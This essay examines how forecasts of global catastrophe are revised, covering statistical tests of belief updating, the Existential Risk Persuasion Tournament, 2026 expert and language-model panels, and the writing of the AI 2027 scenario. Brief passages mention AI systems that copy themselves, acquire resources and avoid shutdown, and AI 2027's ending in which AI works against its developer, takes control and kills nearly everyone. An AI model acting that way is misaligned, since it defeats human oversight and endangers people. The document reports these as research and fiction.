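None of these results shows that people exaggerate disasters. Positive excess means estimates tend to move back towards 50%, which is upwards for an unlikely event and downwards for a likely one. Ordinary overreaction can cause this even when good and bad news are equally strong. Suppose a forecaster at 5% receives a signal from a warning system that is right 80% of the time. The correct estimate is 17.4% after an alarm and 1.3% after an all-clear, which averages 5%. A forecaster who overreacts by counting the signal twice goes to 45.7% or 0.3%,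 which averages 10.8%. Their average estimate more than doubles, although they treat both signals the same way, because there is much more room for error above 5% than below it.

In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A convincing story about a disaster is often weak evidence that the disaster will happen. If a forecaster gives the story too much weight, their estimate could therefore drift upwards even if imagining the disaster had no effect of its own.

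### Predicting revisions from earlier revisions

If a forecaster's revisions are rational, the last one should not help anyone predict the next. The economist William Nordhaus proposed testing this in 1987. In its simplest form, the test fits a line through pairs of successive revisions:

next revision = a + b × last revision + error

Both a and b should be zero if revisions are unbiased. A positive b means a rise tends to be followed by another rise, as if the forecaster were absorbing news too slowly. A negative b means the forecaster tends to overshoot and then go back. A positive a with a b of zero means the estimate drifts upwards regardless of the previous change.

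For the path 5, 15, 5, 15, 10%, b is about −0.9 and a is about 1.3 points, so the forecaster reversed most of each revision while drifting slightly upwards. Three pairs of revisions provide almost no evidence, but the example shows how the test separates swings (b) from drift (a). Nordhaus found that economic forecasts tended to change too smoothly, with a revision often followed by more in the same direction.

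Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used a related method in 2015, comparing revisions with the errors that remained afterwards. If forecasters raise their prediction of inflation and inflation then tends to exceed the new prediction, they did not raise it enough. When the average prediction among professional forecasters in the United States rose by one point, inflation ended up about 1.2 points above the new prediction.

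Such a result can arise even if no individual forecaster was too cautious. Each may have reacted correctly to a different piece of the news, so that their average moved only part of the way. In later work on macroeconomic forecasts, Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals often overreacted even when the average underreacted. A panel's average estimate of a catastrophe's probability could likewise rise too slowly while many of its members revise their own estimates too much.

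Regressions also need enough variation in the record. If a forecaster adds exactly two points after every scenario, there is no line to fit, although the drift is obvious. In that case it is better to test whether the average revision is zero. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, people started with an estimate that was ten points too high and then reacted to evidence correctly. With 100 such records, a test of the average revision detected the problem 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the excess-movement test. The starting estimates were near 50%, where the excess-movement test is hardly sensitive to drift. With starting estimates of 5%, the two tests would give much more similar results.

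### Likelihoods stated in advance

The tests so far don't require knowing what evidence a forecaster received. Tetlock tested revision more directly in his research for *Expert Political Judgment*. Before an event, he asked experts how likely it was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the outcome should change their confidence in their own view, and compared this with the actual change.

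Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory on which two countries will probably stay at peace. The expert puts the chance of war at 10% if the theory is right and 40% if a rival theory is right. If war breaks out, Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

so the expert's confidence in the theory should fall by 30 points. If peace holds, it should rise by 5.7 points, to 85.7%.

According to LeCompte, hedgehogs whose forecasts had been wrong revised their beliefs by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for foxes. When their forecasts had been right, hedgehogs made 80% of the required revision and foxes 60%. Some hedgehogs became more confident in their view after being wrong.

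In the example, a hedgehog would lose 5.7 points of confidence after a war and gain 4.6 after peace. By the expert's own figures, war has an overall chance of 16%, so the hedgehog's confidence should be expected to rise by

0.84 × 4.6 − 0.16 × 5.7 = about 3 points

per forecast, although the correct average is zero. If the expert's theory were that a catastrophe is coming, this habit alone could produce a steady upward drift. The fox would lose 17.7 points or gain 3.4, which almost exactly cancels out. Foxes therefore react too little to evidence in both directions without drifting towards their own view, and a test of the average revision would miss their error.

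Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts also nearly always calculated the odds of an event as if their view of the world were right, when they were supposed to account for the chance that it was wrong. The expert in the example would put the chance of war at 10%, when their own answers imply 16%.

The method depends on people writing down the likelihoods before they know the outcome, because otherwise they can adjust them to justify whatever they now believe. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that rival schools of thought negotiate such commitments. People who disagree about a catastrophe could do the same for events that should happen sooner, such as a treaty lapsing or a safety test failing. They would have to agree on events that their views predict differently,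 though, and there are none if both sides expect the next ten years to look the same until the disaster either happens or doesn't.

### Separating bias, information and noise

Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Tetlock, developed the BIN (bias, information, noise) model in 2021 to explain why some forecasters are more accurate than others. In the model, an event happens when the sum of everything that influences it passes a threshold, and forecasters perceive this sum imperfectly. Bias is a constant shift in what they perceive. Information is the part of their perception that varies with the true sum, and noise is the part that varies for irrelevant reasons.

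Suppose 10 of 100 questions resolve "yes" and one group of forecasters answers 10% every time. A second group writes scenarios first. If it answers 15% every time, the scenarios have added bias. If it averages 46% on the questions that resolve "yes" and 6% on the others, the scenarios have added information, and the overall average is still 10%. If its answers range from 0% to 20% with no relation to the outcomes, the scenarios have added noise. The model estimates all three together because writing scenarios can change more than one of them.

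Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's tournament data and found that training in probability, working in teams and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy largely by reducing noise. The result for training was surprising because the project had designed it to correct biases.

The BIN model is well suited to studying how scenarios affect forecasts because it distinguishes learning from inflated confidence. But it needs many questions with known outcomes, so researchers could only use it to test scenarios about events more ordinary than catastrophes.

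### The Martingale Score for language models

Researchers have also used the martingale property to test how language models reason. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the beliefs it expressed later. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and rated how strongly it supported the statement in question, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

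change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

and called β₁ the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that models which start out believing something tend to talk themselves further into it than models which start out doubting it.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It was smallest for forecasting questions, averaging 0.037. At that rate, a model that starts at 90% and one that starts at 10% move about three points further apart with each step. The average was 0.103 for debates about values and 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Setups with higher scores tended to produce less accurate forecasts.

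When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, the score was negative in 12 of 18 cases, but none of the scores differed significantly from zero. These results may not apply to current systems. The models that He and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, are far behind today's best, and the study did not systematically cover models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

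The Martingale Score would miss an overall rise in estimates, which is the drift scenario writers need to worry about. If writing a scenario raised every estimate by seven points, the intercept β₀ would be seven points and the slope β₁ would be zero. If it raised low estimates more than high ones, as it might if most of the scenarios described unlikely disasters, β₁ would even be negative. To tell whether scenarios inflate a model's forecasts, researchers should look at the average change as well as the slope.

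### Why the tests fail for catastrophes

All of these methods work best with many independent questions that resolve quickly, which forecasters of global catastrophe don't have.

The martingale property holds on average across all the futures a forecaster thought possible, but only one of them happens. Suppose a rational forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance within ten years and thinks the risk is the same every year. After five quiet years, the estimate should have fallen to about 2.5%, because half the period has passed. In 95% of possible histories the estimate sinks slowly to zero, and in the other 5% it jumps to 100%, which offsets the declines.

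Anyone who studies such forecasts in a world without catastrophes will see only the declines. If 20 independent catastrophes each have a 5% chance of happening within ten years, there is a 36% chance that none will. Every rational forecaster's estimates will then seem to have drifted downwards. A forecaster whose estimate is still 5% after five years without any relevant news will look steady, but an upward bias may have cancelled out the decline that should have occurred.

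Economists have found a similar problem in forecasts of interest rates. As rates fell, professional forecasters overestimated them year after year. Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argue that even rational people can make such repeated errors while learning how a slow-moving process behaves. The errors would cancel out across many possible histories, but they can persist within the single history that forecasters live through.

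Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because they react to the same events. If a thousand people raise their estimates of the chance of a pandemic after the same outbreak, their revisions are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in the tournament data by treating forecasts of the same event as related, which was possible because they had 291 events.

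Researchers cannot use Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression or the BIN model until a question resolves, because both require the outcome. They can calculate the average revision and the excess movement while a question is open, but the record then lacks the final revision, which may be large enough to balance the rest.

A short experiment could avoid part of this problem. Suppose 40 people each write a scenario about a different disaster in a week without relevant news, and their average estimate rises from 5% to 12%. If their revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average rise of 7 points has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. It would still be unclear whether the writers had been carried away by their stories or had worked out consequences of facts they already knew. The larger difficulty is finding 40 unrelated disasters, since the financial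 crash in one scenario may cause the war in another.

The martingale property applies to the probability that a specific event happens by a fixed date, such as a nuclear war before 2040. If a forecaster is asked every January about the chance of "a nuclear war within the next ten years", the property doesn't apply, because each question covers a different period, and the forecaster can answer 5% every year without inconsistency.

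The rule doesn't apply to median dates either. Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050. The median date is 2030. A report due next month is equally likely to raise the probability of 2030 to 100% or lower it to 20%. These average 60%, as the rule requires. But the median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2050, so the forecaster should expect it to slip by ten years on average, and no report could bring it forward. A later section covers the AI 2027 forecasters' changing dates, which are therefore hard to judge by this rule unless the forecasters also gave the probability of the same event by the same year each time.

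## What expert panels on catastrophic risk show about changing minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. It lasted from June to October and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. Clancy's evidence that people worried about AI also worry more about asteroids came from this tournament.

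Sources disagree about how many people were in each group. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count is probably right, because a reader commenting on the summary says that one of the superforecasters' medians was based on 88 people's forecasts.

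### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first gave their probabilities and reasons alone. They then revised them in teams of similar people, such as superforecasters with other superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

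The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the final medians for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
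| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the risk from natural causes, for which geological and astronomical records provide a base rate. Karger took this as a sign that experts don't give higher probabilities to every unlikely event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The clearest movement was on extinction caused by AI, where the experts' median estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

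Even that change may not be due to persuasion. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger accepted that the dropouts made changes in belief hard to measure, and added that news about AI during those months might also have affected the experts.

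But neither median rose. The participants wrote more than five million words, many of them about how disasters could happen, and finished slightly less worried about AI than they had started. This suggests that writing about a catastrophe doesn't always make it seem more likely. A forecaster who spends a week alone with a new scenario may react differently, because the participants were writing for critics and many had probably thought about these dangers for years.

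Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

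That pattern could also arise even if the forecasters are reasoning well. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2060 will give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an extreme one for 2100. And people who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that written comments could settle such complex questions. Karger saw excellent exchanges as well as poor ones. In one, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

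### Who was right in the short run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

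| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but they had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

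Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, and a formula that assumes no change will score well every year until a catastrophe happens.

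Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about each of the long-run risks. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. Karger had expected an unclear result, because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried (the top and bottom thirds) had made similar short-run forecasts, and if two people both give an event a 20% chance, we can't use its outcome to tell which of them is right about 2100.

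These results give little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38% over the other as the probability of extinction caused by AI. They do show that the superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of the danger, were also more surprised by how fast AI improved. A superforecaster who thought AI was safe because it would develop slowly should now be more worried, but one who trusted regulation to control it has less reason to change their estimate.

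### The adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament said that participants had spread their effort over too many topics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore had 22 people focus on one disagreement for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI risk very low probabilities. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources.

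The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard in the project were not why they changed their estimates.

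The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours, and Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them to agreement.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", which are questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. For each candidate, they gave the probability of a "yes" and said what they would then think of the long-run risk. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much each side could expect to learn and how far the gap between the two sides should shrink. (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had experts generate informative questions of this kind.)

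One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In 2023, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. By the martingale property, a negative result should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%.

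A crux can shrink the gap even though neither side expects its own estimate to change on average. Say the concerned group gives the same discovery a 30% chance, and would go from 25% to 32% if it happened and to 22% if it didn't. Its average is still 25%. But the sceptics, who consider the discovery very unlikely, should expect the concerned group to end up at

0.01 × 32% + 0.99 × 22% = 22.1%

so by their odds the gap will shrink by about 2.9 points. By the concerned group's odds, the sceptics will average 0.36%, and the gap will shrink by less than 0.3 points. Each side mostly expects the other to come round.

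Based on the participants' real answers, one of the best cruxes should close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities are often discussed but were not strong cruxes. Whether their own peers would change their minds was also a highly informative question for both groups.

The 5% could be too low. The researchers examined one question at a time, but several surprises in the same direction might move people much further. Participants also had to predict their own reactions, and people tend to react less to a hypothetical fact than to one they learn. A sceptic who says 1% might end up well above that after reading the evaluator's report.

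### What explained the remaining gap

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

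The groups were also much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. If the risk were the same every year, the sceptics' 30% would imply a chance of about 2.7% before 2100. Their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that, so they must have expected most of the danger to come later or to be less severe than an existential catastrophe.

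The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and feared a similar fate for humans once AI was far more capable than they were. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

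A reader of the study thought this last description was misleading, because the concerned group began its summary of its own view by claiming that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The sceptics left this claim out when they summarised that view. Each side could therefore accuse the other of relying on a long chain of events.

Nobody in either project compared people who wrote scenarios with people who didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues' questions for future research include how people's different stories about AI affect their forecasts. The projects do show that estimates can remain far apart after months of exposure to the other side's stories. A forecaster who has already settled on a number may therefore be much harder to influence than the students in experiments on imagination.

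### How the format changes the number

The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. The median answer was 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, roughly between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again while showing them the probabilities of eight to ten rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

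The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. By comparison, the forecaster who went from 5% to 12% changed their estimate by a factor of 2.4. Anyone comparing estimates from before and after a scenario therefore has to ask for them in exactly the same way.

The new format added examples and expressed chances as "1 in X" instead of percentages. One reader of the tournament announcement thought the switch to "1 in X" mattered more, because people see percentages mostly in questions with likely answers, such as elections, and odds mostly in connection with lotteries. Another expected the examples of very rare events to matter more.

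A follow-up survey suggests that the low figures may not be accurate either. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" without having a particular number in mind. High figures can be just as imprecise. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

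Examples can improve an estimate when people know something about the subject. In the interview with Karger, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than 1 in a million Americans die from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that about 1 in 300,000 die from lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000. She could compare lightning with stings because she had some idea how common each was, but few people could compare lightning with AI in the same way.

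The organisers had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024. One of the institute's staff expected it to affect them less, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. But an effect one thousandth as large would still divide the experts' estimate by 600, lowering it from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

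### Why scores hardly punish exaggeration

Even in a large tournament, the usual scores would barely detect someone who greatly exaggerates small risks. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 5%, the expected cost in Brier score is

(0.05 − 0.001)² = 0.0024

Saying 60% when the true probability is 70% adds a penalty of 0.01, about four times the penalty for exaggerating a rare danger fiftyfold. A forecaster can therefore make up for that exaggeration by being slightly more accurate about one election.

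In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this central to their case against using such forecasts in policy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally common. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. To be 95% sure that the first gets the better score, an evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, a common alternative.

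The figures are so large because only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and the error barely worsens the score on those events. Averaged over all events, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by about a millionth, and chance makes the scores vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a good record on elections is no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of extinction.

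Their conclusion seems right for extinction, but the trillion figure depends on the two forecasters in the example answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the chance variation would cancel out. An evaluator could also look only at events to which the second forecaster gave exactly 1%. About 1,200 of those would be enough to distinguish the two forecasters at a threshold of two standard errors, because roughly 6 events would happen instead of the 12 implied by the forecasts. Researchers could collect that many forecasts about rare accidents or diseases, but there aren't 1,200 possible extinctions to test, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare accidents may still be wrong about AI.

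Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages forecasters to err on the high side. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty for 0% is infinite. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 5% adds 0.148 to the average penalty, while saying 5% when the truth is 0.1% adds 0.046. With the Brier score, both errors add 0.0024. They infer from the logarithmic score's asymmetry that a forecaster with a wide range of possible estimates should choose one near the top.

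That inference goes too far, because both scores reward people for reporting the average of their range. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, has an average of about 1%. That is far above the 0.01% they consider most likely, but it is the correct probability under the law of total probability. In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that scores reward the average, though they suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. The penalties also can't have directly inflated the tournament's main figures for 2100, which come from answers that no score rewarded.

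Readers of the essay objected that unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high, so policies should also work well if the risk is large. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection. They set possible underestimates aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI have to justify the high estimates. That argument concerns the burden of proof in politics and doesn't make low estimates any more accurate. The superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the AI progress that occurred, which shows that estimates in this field can also be too low.

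### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward forecasters for accuracy, so the tournament also used reciprocal scoring. For the long-run risks, participants first gave their own probability without any reward. They then predicted the answers that the superforecasters and the experts would give, and the organisers rewarded them for coming close. The idea is that if a group is likely to reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one.

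Karger and others tested two ways of rewarding forecasters, using 1,500 members of the public and questions that would soon have an answer. A third of the participants received no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded for accuracy, and a third were rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

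Reciprocal scoring may work less well for catastrophes. If a group wrongly believes that a danger is negligible, the method rewards people for predicting that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament has published its medians, the easiest strategy in the next one is to repeat them. Agreement would then increase without any new evidence.

In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views also gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe. This would favour the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting disasters. But people often assume that others think as they do, which makes predictions more accurate for those whose own views are close to the group's. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were, but this error doesn't show that they were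 wrong about AI.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which participants considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical work. The table gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The overall figures, which do not assume either scenario, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

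| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

A reader can use these figures for a rough coherence check. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a probability of w, the figures for 2050 would have to satisfy

w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1% = 2%

which makes w 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 37.5% for 2100. All three should match, because the scenarios always describe progress by 2030, whatever year the catastrophe question asks about.

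Each forecaster's answers could still be coherent despite the mismatch, because progress could fall between slow and rapid, which would change the weights. If a middle course carried a 2% risk by 2050, then probabilities of 45% for slow progress, 40% for the middle course and 15% for rapid progress would also produce 2% overall.

Medians don't have to combine exactly either. Here are three imaginary experts, each perfectly coherent:

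| Expert | Slow | Rapid | Probability of rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 75% | 4% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 50% | 4% |

The medians imply a 75% chance of rapid progress, but the median expert gives it 50%. Researchers have to check each person's answers separately to find real incoherence.

The panel's 5% estimate for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI had advanced much faster than those experts expected. Different people answered each time, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism event, so they may already have been unusually worried.

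The panel's superforecasters don't regard AI as harmless. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

### What the language models forecast

In September 2026, the institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts from an ensemble of four language models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The ensemble's forecast is the median of the four models' answers. On 10 September, it was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

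The ensemble's 6% is three times the experts' overall figure and higher than their 5% for rapid progress. The models must therefore assign a higher risk to AI than the experts do at a given rate of progress. A forecast of faster progress can't alone explain the gap, because with the experts' risk estimates for each scenario, even complete certainty of rapid progress would produce only 5%.

The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI systems have matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that forecasters disagree about what such a result means. Many think AI is strong on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, and weaker where data are sparse. Data on AI catastrophe are extremely sparse. The models were also probably trained on many of the same arguments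 and published estimates, so four of them provide much less evidence than four independent forecasters would.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as cases in an epidemic. At long horizons, more capable models did worse because they raised the top of the range to follow the growth, which left it far too high when the growth ended. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no forecasts from the same simulated worlds, so a benchmark of yes-or-no questions can miss this weakness.

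One model's forecast of Brazilian inflation, based on data for 1985 to 1989, included the possibility that a currency reform would stop the rise but followed the trend anyway. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model that extends the growth of AI capabilities in the same way might overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The ensemble's 6% estimate, however, is for a yes-or-no question, and its members are newer than most of the models in the study, so the estimate may not contain this error.

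## AI 2027 and its authors' changing forecasts

Unlike the projects described so far, one small team has left a record of its forecasts from before it wrote a long scenario to well after. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates about a race between American and Chinese AI companies. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland published forecasts before and after it, but mostly of when AI would reach certain abilities rather than how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

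### How the team wrote the story

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025 and working out what would follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

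The forecaster who went from 5% to 12% had chosen a disaster in advance. The AI 2027 team weren't aiming for a particular ending, but they did have a date in mind. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began.

The exercises gave them ideas they hadn't had before. Kokotajlo described one in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Players used advanced AI to design reliable lie detectors, which let rival governments check that the other side was keeping a treaty. The president then used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Such a discovery can justify changing a forecast, but here the detectors made both peace and disaster easier to reach, so it's unclear which way the forecast should move.

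Lifland described a weakness of always writing down the likeliest next event. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the likeliest event every month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one in 30 months is

1 − 0.97³⁰ = 60%

The finished story will be too smooth. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thought they probably hadn't included enough strange events.

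### What the models contributed

The team published several quantitative forecasts with the story. According to Lifland, the story's treatment of computing power and of the goals AI systems would have came largely from the forecasts on those subjects. The team later finished a timelines forecast of when AI would automate coding and a takeoff forecast of how quickly it would then become superhuman at everything. By that stage, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts mainly explained reasoning the team already had.

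By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move faster than the story only about a fifth of the time.

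The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 20%, 2029 15%, and spreads the other 40% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, and the event has a 75% chance of happening after 2027.

### Why there are two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when a committee of officials and executives learns that the leading company's AI may be working against it. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. AI systems gradually take control of the United States and China and eventually kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause and reassess, the company builds safer systems, and people stay in control.

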